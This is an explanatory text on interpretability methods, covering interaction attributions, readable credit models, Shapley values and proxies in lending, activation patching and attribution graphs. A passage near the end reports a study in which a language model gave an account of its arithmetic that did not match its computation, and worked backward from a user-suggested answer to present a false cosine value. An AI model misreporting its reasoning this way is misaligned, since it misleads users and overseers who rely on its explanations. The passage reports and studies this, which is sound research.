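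In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten at equal accuracy. They found that important interactions tend to come with others among fewer of the same inputs. If a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually do too. In two tasks, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top group were also top groups. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern well, so the method trains them to imitate the language model on partly hidden texts and reads the interactions off the trees. In both tasks, about 200 coefficients were as accurate as the full list. The method does worse when a large interaction has no smaller ones within it, as in a rule that approves people with exactly one of two strengths.

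The trees can also imitate the model imperfectly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, calculate the trees' interactions exactly, then use the same model runs to estimate a correction for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than earlier ones, often by orders of magnitude. For larger groups of inputs, the correction can add more noise than it removes, so they recommend it for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k the size of the largest group. They could run exhaustive checks only up to 25 inputs. Many of the tabular models they explained were themselves boosted trees, which may favour a method based on trees, but the advantage held for other kinds of model too.

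Modelling interactions is useful even when the goal is a single number per input. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reports that modelling roughly 1,000 interactions reduced the error in estimated Shapley values at least sixfold, compared with a method that ignored them. Including too many increased the error again because the procedure began to fit noise.

### Models with terms people can read

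A lender can avoid the search by training a model that contains only readable terms, such as a generalised additive model, which is a constant plus one curve per input. Some versions add a limited number of pair terms, each of which can be drawn as a coloured grid. The traditional credit scorecard is a simple additive model in which each category of an input, such as a range of utilisation, is worth a fixed number of points regardless of the other inputs.

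Leaving out an interaction makes the scores less accurate, but it may not change the decisions. The closest additive approximation to the both-needed rule for the four extreme applicants is 40I + 40P − 20. It gives them −20, 20, 20 and 60 points instead of 0, 0, 0 and 80. With a threshold of 60, all four decisions stay the same, but the two rules disagree about some applicants between these extremes. For example, an applicant at (0.8, 1) scores 64 under the original rule and 52 under the approximation.

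Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with readable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be equivalent to the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that, for tables of meaningful inputs, complex models are often no more accurate than well-built simple ones. This is plausible because many models can fit the same data about equally well, as she discussed in work with Fisher and Dominici, and some of those models may be readable.

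For a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, with 23 inputs. Rudin and her colleagues entered a model that groups the inputs into readable subscores, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. But they made the comparison themselves, on a single dataset, and their model used subscores instead of pair terms, so the result gives little indication of what a large lender would lose by limiting a model to a few pair terms.

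Readable terms also make some errors easier to find. In a 2015 study of pneumonia patients, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that an additive model with pair terms had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, probably because hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively. Because the model had a separate term for asthma, the researchers could see the problem and correct it.

One objection to readable models is that even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive across millions of loans. Another is that readable terms can mislead when inputs move together. If each applicant's income and payment history had equal values, 80IP and 80I² would give identical scores, and no one could tell from the data whether the model needed a pair term or a curve for income alone. Two lenders could then publish different, equally readable models that made the same decisions. These objections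 are weaker than they might seem, because a lender can train both a readable model and a less readable one and compare their accuracy before choosing.

### What a complete list describes

A complete list of terms for one applicant and one reference reproduces the score of every mix of the two. The impossibility theorem for attributions does not rule this out, because the list has one number per group of inputs instead of one per input. But the list covers only two values of each input. If the applicant earns £80,000 and the reference earns £30,000, the list does not determine the score at £50,000. To describe the whole decision rule, the terms must be functions, with a value for every income and every combination of inputs.

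Even that description does not determine the internal computation, since the two programs for the either-suffices rule have identical terms. Butler and colleagues make the same distinction, presenting the search for important combinations as a first step towards studying how a model computes with them.

A complete description can also be unreadable. Someone can study 23 curves and ten grids, but probably not 253 grids. A term with three inputs doesn't fit on a flat chart. Kang and colleagues warn that reading interactions by hand is slow, even though their lists for long reviews contain fewer than 100 terms.

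The number of terms depends partly on the form of the description. Suppose any one of ten strengths is enough to earn 80 points. The Möbius transform turns this short rule into 1,023 terms, each either +80 or −80. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses both AND terms, which apply when every input in a group is present, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is, so it can express the rule as a single OR term. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that a list of such terms can predict a language model's output for every possible selection of visible inputs. But with enough terms, a list can match any set of outputs, so a match alone doesn't show that the model is simple. The list helps a reader only if a short version still predicts the outputs well.

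## Inputs that stand in for other variables

The columns in real lending data carry overlapping information, but all the methods so far treat them as separate. High earners, for example, tend to take out larger loans and pay lower interest rates, so a model that never reads the income column can still treat them differently from other applicants. An input that carries information about another variable is a proxy for it. Saying that a model uses income can therefore mean either that it reads the income column or that its scores depend on information about income from any column.

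Payment history is spread across several columns. A credit file might list missed payments over the last 12 months, missed payments over the last 24, the worst arrears on any account and the number of debts in collection. People who look bad in one of these columns usually look bad in the others.

### Two columns for the same fact

Suppose a lender buys payment histories from two credit bureaus and stores them in columns A and B, which match for nearly every customer. It retrains its model several times on slightly different samples. The table shows four additive models it might get. For each model, it lists how much A and B contribute to the score of an applicant with 1 in every column, compared with an applicant with 0 in every column. The table's last column gives the score of a borderline applicant with an income of 0.7, whose two records differ slightly (A = 0.80 and B = 0.82).

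| Model | Formula | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Borderline applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40I + 40A | 40 | 0 | 60.0 |
| B only | 40I + 40B | 0 | 40 | 60.8 |
| Shared | 40I + 20A + 20B | 20 | 20 | 60.4 |
| Opposed | 40I + 100A − 60B | 100 | −60 | 58.8 |

Whenever A and B match, all four models give the same score. If A and B match for every past customer, the models are equally accurate on past data, so that data can't be used to choose between them. Yet an auditor would see the contribution of payment history move from one column to the other between retrainings. In the opposed model, B gets a negative contribution, although customers with good records in B get high scores. That model also rejects the borderline applicant, whom the other three approve.

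The training method often determines which of these models the lender gets. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) notes that Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group. The absolute weights of A and B add up to 40 in the A-only, B-only and shared models, so the penalty is the same for all three. A handful of customers with mismatched records can then determine which column gets all the weight. Elastic Net also penalises the squares of the weights, which add up to 1,600 if one column has all the weight and 800 if the columns share it equally, so it favours sharing.

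When related inputs share a contribution, ranking them individually can hide how much they contribute together. In the shared model, payment history as a whole contributes as much as income, but each payment history column contributes only half as much. With ten matching columns, each would contribute 4 points, and a list of the top five inputs might leave out payment history altogether. Adding up the contributions of related columns before ranking avoids this, but only if someone knows which columns are related.

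### Two ways to remove an input

SHAP has to fill in an application's missing inputs, and if the inputs are correlated, there is more than one reasonable way to do it. With x for the applicant, X for a randomly chosen background applicant and S for the group of known inputs, the two main options are:

- Interventional: F(S) = average of f(x's values for S, X's values for the rest). This takes the missing values from every background applicant, whatever the known values are, so it breaks the link between them.
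- Conditional: F(S) = average of f(X) over those applicants who have the same values for S as x. This keeps the link, because people with the same income also tend to have similar loans.

As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two agree only when the inputs are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example in which they disagree. In lending terms, suppose a model's score is 80I, so it uses only income, I. The application also has a column, M, for whether the applicant has a mortgage. Half of the applicants have good income and a mortgage, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the average scores are as follows.

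| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Income | 80 | 80 |
| Mortgage | 40 | 80 |
| Income and mortgage | 80 | 80 |

The versions differ only when the mortgage is the one known input. The interventional average still includes people with poor income, while the conditional average covers only mortgage holders, who all have good income. The contribution of the mortgage column is therefore

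- interventional: ½ × [(40 − 40) + (80 − 80)] = 0
- conditional: ½ × [(80 − 40) + (80 − 80)] = 20

Income gets the remaining credit, 40 points under the interventional version and 20 under the conditional one. So the conditional version gives as much credit to a column the program never reads as it does to income, the only column the program reads.

### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing and colleagues think this shows that the interventional version is correct. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income may affect who gets a mortgage, or a third factor may affect both, but the program's output depends only on the numbers entered, and anyone can enter a good income with no mortgage. Working out the effect of an entry therefore requires no theory of how incomes and mortgages are related. They add that SHAP was originally justified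 using the conditional average, and that its software used the interventional average only as an approximation. They think the interventional average was the right choice, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average were a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from the dummy axiom, which says that an input the model doesn't use should get no credit. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the measurements. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that if a lender removed an input for fairness, these values could mislead an auditor into thinking the model still used it.

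Sundararajan and Najmi also found that this method gives every input an equal share of the credit when nobody else in the data has any of the applicant's exact values. Fixing any one input then leaves only the applicant, so the first input fixed gets the whole difference from the average score, and each input comes first equally often. An analyst can avoid this by counting near matches as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer comparing the applicant with a single reference application.

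One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version scores made-up applicants. In the mortgage example, these include people with a mortgage and poor income, a combination that doesn't appear in the data. This does no harm with a model as simple as 80I, but a complex model can behave erratically on such cases. The conditional version avoids them, but it requires estimating how the inputs vary together, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a non-trivial task.

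Giving credit to a variable the model doesn't use can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest that conditional values could similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers excluded. They acknowledge that there are simpler checks, such as looking at correlations.

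Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data, and they tested one case of each. To test explaining the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. They then reset up to ten of each applicant's inputs to the average, in the order of their Shapley values. Predicted default risk fell much further when they ordered the inputs by interventional values than by conditional ones. This was almost bound to happen, because an input's interventional contribution in such a model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is what the reset removes. The test does show a drawback of using conditional values for this purpose, which is that applicants who follow them may change inputs that the model ignores.

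The researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a Lasso model, ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. Interventional values recovered more of them than before when the researchers replaced Lasso with Elastic Net. That change took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

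For a lender's own model, the interventional version seems the better default, because it gives credit only to columns that the program reads. Anyone with the scores and incomes can check whether scores differ between high and low earners without using Shapley values. Neither version predicts how a raise would change an applicant's score, because a raise can change several columns at once, including debt-to-income ratio. Predicting that requires knowing what causes what, and partly for this reason, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* predicts that fixing Shapley values will require causal reasoning.

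### A default model without income

In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (August 2026), independent researcher Boddupalli removed income from a model that predicts loan defaults to see which inputs would take its place. The Boddupalli dataset covers 1,344,936 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018 that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. He trained boosted decision trees on eleven inputs, then retrained them without income, and then without income or the loan's interest rate. For each model, he measured recall, the percentage of actual defaulters whom the model identified as likely to default.

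| Model | Income under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | Over $100,000 | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 72.84 | 66.69 | 55.98 | 16.86 |
| Without income | 68.84 | 67.50 | 61.35 | 7.49 |
| Without income or interest rate | 62.78 | 63.70 | 59.23 | 3.55 |

The full model missed a far larger share of high-income defaulters than of low-income ones, and removing income closed only about half of the gap. Boddupalli then calculated SHAP values for the high-income defaulters whom the model without income had rated as safe. Interest rate lowered their predicted risk the most, with an average contribution of −0.355, compared with −0.092 for the next input, debt-to-income ratio. High-income defaulters had received slightly lower rates than low-income ones, with medians of 14.49% and 15.31%. He concludes that human underwriters expected high earners to be safe and charged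 them lower rates, and that the model learned this judgement through the interest rate.

The figure of −0.355 is good evidence that low interest rates lowered the predicted risk of these borrowers, but it supports only that part of the explanation. Boddupalli selected people whom the model had rated as safe, so the inputs the model relied on most were likely to have large negative contributions. Low-income defaulters with low rates might show the same pattern, and he doesn't report their average for this model. He also doesn't state how he removed inputs, so part of the −0.355 could be due to correlated columns.

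Removing the interest rate tests the explanation more directly, but the result doesn't fully fit it. The gap shrank because recall fell by about six points for low earners and two for high earners. If favourable pricing had made high-income defaulters harder to detect, one might expect the model to catch more of them without the interest rate, but it caught fewer. Losing a useful predictor could have masked such an improvement, so the result doesn't refute the explanation either. The change after each removal also depends on the order in which Boddupalli removed the inputs, just as an input's contribution depends on the order in which inputs are switched before Shapley's method averages across orders.

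The claim that underwriters set the interest rates based on applicants' incomes is an assumption. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) cites research which found that LendingClub assigned its own risk grades and relied increasingly on nontraditional data, so a statistical model may have played a large part in setting the rates. The rates may also have been based on credit records instead of incomes. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the rates of applicants who differed in income but not in the other facts the lender used. Attributions for the default model cannot show how the rates were set, because the model takes the interest rate as an input and attributions explain only how the model used it.

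Even the model without income or interest rate had some information about income, because its inputs included the debt-to-income ratio. Boddupalli attributes the remaining gap mainly to loan amount, which had a rank correlation of 0.48 with income, and to home ownership. A logistic regression on the same inputs produced a similar gap, which suggests that the gap comes from the data and not from one type of model.

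### Inputs that cancel noise

A model can also rely on an input that has no relationship with repayment. Suppose people repay their loans exactly when they have £1,000 in savings, but the lender can see only their bank balance and the date of their last payday. The balance B, in thousands of pounds, is S + T, where S is 1 for people with savings and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 for people whose pay has just arrived and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of S and T are equally common, so T is unrelated to repayment. But the lender can work out T from the payday date and subtract it from the balance to find the savings, so its model is 80(B − T).

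T does not predict repayment on its own, because half of applicants repay both when their pay has just arrived and when it has not. It helps only because it removes the part of the balance unrelated to savings. Statisticians call an input like T a suppressor variable.

An applicant with B = 1 and T = 1 has no savings and scores 0, which is 40 points below average. The interventional contributions are 80 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the balance and −80 × (1 − 0.5) = −40 for the payday. People who have just been paid are not bad risks, but a reader could easily conclude from these contributions that they are. Conditional values don't solve the problem. They give −20 to each input, because knowing T still changes the average score once B is known.

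In 2026 Stefan Haufe and colleagues argued that attribution lacks a defined target, meaning that developers have not specified what a correct attribution would be. The correct attribution for a suppressor such as T depends on the target. T deserves credit if an attribution should show what the program reads, because changing T changes the score by 80 points, but it deserves zero if the attribution should show which facts are associated with repayment. Defenders of interventional Shapley values can reply that their target is well defined, since a formula states which averages to compare. That target suits an engineer debugging the model, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which facts predict repayment, and that reader can't tell from the number alone that it measures something else.

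### The input fallacy

US law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age and marital status. A lender might try to comply by keeping these characteristics and their proxies out of its model. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have let lenders defend a model by showing that none of its factors were close proxies for protected characteristics. The final rule, issued in 2020, left this out. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that inspecting inputs can't control what a machine-learning model does, and calls the reliance on it the "input fallacy".

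She demonstrates this with a hypothetical lender. Using Boston-area mortgage applications with more than 40 variables each, she trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants to predict default, then applied it to another 2,000. The model didn't use race, but it still predicted higher risks for minority applicants overall. When she also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the groups' median predictions shrank but did not disappear. Some of the shrinkage occurred because predictions vary less from person to person when a model has fewer inputs.

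Removing the variables most correlated with a protected characteristic is not enough to hide it, because the remaining variables can predict it together even if none does alone. For example, if people belong to a group exactly when their answers to two yes-or-no questions match, each answer can be uncorrelated with membership even though the two together determine it. Gillis tested how well the other variables predict protected characteristics. She measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. She got 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status.

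Intuition is also a poor guide to which inputs are proxies, according to Gillis. She reports that ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than zip code areas did, although zip codes are the classic example of a proxy for race. But her article gives accuracy figures of 0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for zip code areas, which would mean that zip code areas predicted better. Her description of the curves matches her conclusion, so the two labels are probably swapped, but the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

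Excluding race can even increase disparities. Gillis simulates a case in which ability is equally common in two groups and determines who repays, but one group faces discrimination in college admissions. For illustration, suppose half of each group has high ability and repays. Of these high-ability people, 80% in the majority group and 40% in the minority group attend college, and nobody else does. Among people without college, 10 in 60 of the majority and 30 in 80 of the minority then repay. A model without race as an input must give both groups of non-college applicants the same score, which underrates the minority applicants. A model that used race could correct this, though Gillis notes that doing so might be illegal.

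The Boston data don't record defaults, so Gillis simulated them with a model of which applications lenders had rejected, scaled to published default rates. The gap in predicted risk may therefore partly reproduce how lenders once treated minority applicants, and she warns against reading the figures as real-world observations. The results for age and marital status don't have this weakness, because they use only recorded facts. They show that a model could work out these characteristics, but not that a default model does. Gillis thinks a default model is most likely to do so when the characteristic itself helps to predict default, as age might.

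The opposing view is that the law requires scrutiny of inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes an "Input Accountability Test" based on employment discrimination cases, and argues that judging models by accuracy alone conflicts with long-standing law. Gillis describes the test as splitting each input into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder, and barring the input if the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic. This goes further than deleting suspicious inputs, because the result depends on why an input is useful.

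It still checks inputs one at a time, though, which can go wrong, as in the bank balance example. T is the part of the balance that doesn't predict repayment. If recent paydays were more common in one racial group, the test would bar the balance, even though the model subtracts T and its scores depend only on savings. Gillis's own objections are that nobody knows the true causes of default well enough to approve inputs in advance, and that limiting lenders to traditional inputs would shut out people without a credit history. In 2010, about 11% of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old for a widely available model to score.

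Gillis proposes that regulators instead test a model's outcomes, by running it on a set of borrowers and comparing the results for different groups. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) develops another outcome-based test and applies it to about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender. The test uses profits because a lender that earns more from one group's loans may be charging that group more than its risk justifies. Neither test requires identifying a model's proxies, so both work however many it uses. But a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so repayment data can't directly show whether it was right to refuse other applicants.

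## How the model computes its score from the inputs

A lender could know a model's score for every possible application and still not know how the model calculates it. The both-needed rule depends on the product of income and payment history, but a program can get that product without ever multiplying one by the other:

IP = [(I + P)² − (I − P)²] / 4

For an applicant with I = 0.8 and P = 0.5, a program that multiplies the inputs gets 0.4. A program that uses the right-hand side adds the inputs to get 1.3 and subtracts them to get 0.3. It squares both results to get 1.69 and 0.09, subtracts 0.09 from 1.69, and divides by 4, which also gives 0.4. Both programs then multiply 0.4 by 80 and output a score of 32.

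Integrated gradients gives the two programs the same contributions, because programs with equal scores everywhere also have equal derivatives. Shapley values are also the same for both programs, because they are calculated only from scores. This property, called implementation invariance, is sensible in a method that divides up scores, because rewriting the code without changing the scores shouldn't change an applicant's contributions. But no method with this property can show which program the lender runs.

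The program that squares works more like a neural network. A layer in a simple network forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies the same fixed function to each sum. If that function is squaring, the layer can square I + P and I − P, but it cannot directly multiply I by P.

### Rules that agree on every tested applicant

Investigators see scores for a limited number of applicants, and very different calculations can produce those same scores. For example, a model can require both good income and a good payment history by multiplying the two inputs, by taking the smaller one, or by adding them, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with zero.

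| Applicant (I, P) | 80IP | 80 min(I, P) | 80 max(0, I + P − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 51.2 | 64 | 48 |

An auditor who tested only the four extreme applicants would find no difference between the three rules. For the applicant at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the rules also have the same Shapley values, 40 for each input, and the same interaction, +80. But only the second rule approves the applicant with 0.8 on both inputs.

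With two inputs, one more test application would show which rule the lender uses, but 20 inputs have too many combinations to test. An auditor who could see that the program compares the two inputs and keeps the smaller one would know what it does with (0.5, 0.5), or any other pair of inputs, without testing it.

### Finding a variable inside the model

Probing, one way to look inside a neural network, checks whether a layer's activations carry information about a variable, such as an applicant's age. An investigator runs the network on a few thousand applications and records the layer's activations. They then train a second, usually much simpler model, the probe, to predict age from the activations alone, and test it on new applications. If the probe predicts age well, the layer carries information about age.

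According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed networks for information such as grammatical categories and sentence length. They add that the field still has to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network can prove.

A network can contain a variable that it never uses. Suppose one layer contains I, P and the applicant's age, and the next layer computes 80IP and gives age a weight of zero. A probe would recover age perfectly, but changing age in that layer could not affect the score. A probe might also succeed when the network doesn't store age, for example because the layer contains the length of the applicant's credit history, which tends to increase with age.

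The probe can do part of the calculation itself. In the program that squares, the first results are I + P and I − P. Their average is income, which here is (1.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.8. A probe could therefore recover income exactly by averaging them, even though the program works only with the sum and the difference at that stage. The more complicated the probe, the harder it is to know whether the network or the probe computed the variable.

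### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses something it carries, an investigator can change the activations and see what happens to the output. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the standard procedure, activation patching, as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run processes the original input, and the investigator saves all the activations.
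2. The corrupt run processes an altered input that lacks the information under study.
3. The patch run repeats one of these but takes one activation from the other, and the rest of the computation continues as usual.

Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the original value was necessary, while putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the output. In the program that squares, the clean input could be the applicant at (1, 1) and the corrupt input the applicant at (1, 0).

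| Run | I + P | I − P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Corrupt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with the corrupt sum | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Corrupt, with the clean sum | 2 | 1 | 60 |

Replacing the sum in the clean run lowers the score by 60 points, and restoring it in the corrupt run raises the score by 60 points, so the program uses the sum. The program that multiplies the inputs directly has no sum to replace. This experiment can therefore distinguish the two programs, even though running them on any number of applications could not.

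Patching has some of the same problems as changing inputs. No real application produces the activations in the last row, because a sum of 2 and a difference of 1 would require an income of 1.5. Even if a patch has no effect, the network may still use the activation, because another part of the network may supply the same information. Similarly, one good input can hide the effect of the other under the either-suffices rule.

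The result also depends on the value the investigator substitutes for the original. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed.

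These neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model depended on that constant signal, so setting them to zero disrupted it, but the experiment found no evidence that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other particular city. An auditor could make this mistake with a credit model. If a unit outputs roughly 2.5 for everyone, setting it to zero could change every score even though the unit contains no information about the applicant.

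### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks trained for the same task can learn different computations. For example, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition. People use modular addition to add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks' version used 59 numbers instead of 12.

The networks usually learned to arrange the numbers around a circle, so that each number had an angle. Some of them then used the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles and finds the number at the resulting angle. If the angles are α and β, the network has their sines and cosines, and it can locate the sum using

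cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar formula for the sine. This means multiplying values that come from one number by values that come from the other. The networks did this with attention, a mechanism that moves information between positions in the input.

Other networks used what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line between 2 and 8. This algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary network layers can compute easily.

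With a single circle, the Pizza algorithm can't tell possible answers apart when the two numbers are on opposite sides, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. On the 12-hour clock, 5 + 11 makes 4 and 2 + 8 makes 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this problem. It gives a possible answer with angle γ a score of cos(α + β − γ). The Pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos((α − β)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

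Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithms. They compared a standard network with one whose attention was fixed, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. For each network, they measured how much the score of the correct answer varied among pairs the same distance apart, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.17 for the network with fixed attention. Distance therefore explained most of the variation in the second network, as expected if it used the Pizza algorithm. When they isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

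The gradients of the score with respect to the two input numbers gave further evidence. Taking a midpoint treats both numbers alike, so the score should respond in the same way to each. The two gradients had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard network. Both networks had learned to add, but their scores followed different patterns, which correct answers alone would not have revealed.

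The training data were the same in both cases, so they didn't determine the algorithm. Changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined one of the original Pizza networks and argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract method. In both, each group of neurons gives higher scores to answers at roughly regular intervals, for example about every fourth number, and several groups with different intervals combine to single out one answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division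 by several others. The abstract description is shorter and compatible with the detailed one, but only the detailed one explains why some networks have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Modular addition is a small task with a known answer. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active on any one text, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

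For each prompt, the researchers then built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output. They removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two main parallel paths. One estimated the total by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other found the last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorised addition table to combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and get a total ending in 5. The answer that fits both results is 95.

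The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, including a journal reference where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When they swapped it for the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998, which has the expected last digit. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward naming the capital. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

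Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it reveals only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the graphs include error nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another without showing why the model attended to that word.

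### The model's account of its own arithmetic

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the explanation did not describe what the model had done. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. There was no sign of a carrying step, but the graph is incomplete and can't rule one out elsewhere in the model.

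A model's written explanation, including the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer, is another output, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one of the study's examples, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it had written in its steps. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. According to the prompt, a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine.

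The researchers checked this by changing the suggested answer, without looking inside the model. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning always ended at the answer the prompt suggested, while in the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested. The researchers used a few artificial prompts on a model from 2024, and they already had a guess about what they would find. The examples show that written reasoning can be false in this way, but not how often this happens in newer models.

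A language model that assesses loan applications might write that it refused one because of missed payments. Removing the missed payments and running the application again would test whether they made a difference, but not whether they were sufficient for the refusal. *Necessary or Sufficient?* found that tests of necessity and sufficiency can rank the reasons language models cite quite differently. The model might also write that it added up points and compared the total with a limit. That would be a claim about its rule or its computation, and testing it would require scores for many more applications and possibly an examination of the model's activations.

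### Taking the parameters apart

Replacing a model's neurons with features has a basic drawback, which is that the replacement has a different structure and may compute things differently. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work with the parameters themselves. Half of the group works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. The researchers took a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, and split its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform activations from one stage to the next, into simple pieces:

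W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … 

Each piece of the model has an input pattern, V, and an output pattern, U. It adds U to the result in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations match V.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their pieces to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They also required the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces was partly or wholly removed. During training, they searched automatically for the combinations that changed the output most. Without this requirement, the procedure could create a separate piece for every input and reproduce the outputs like a lookup table, without describing how the model works.

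The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each word or word fragment. Many had recognisable roles. For example, when a text contained "< u, v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a 54.7% probability. Removing one piece lowered this to 15.8%, removing another instead lowered it to 24.3%, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%.

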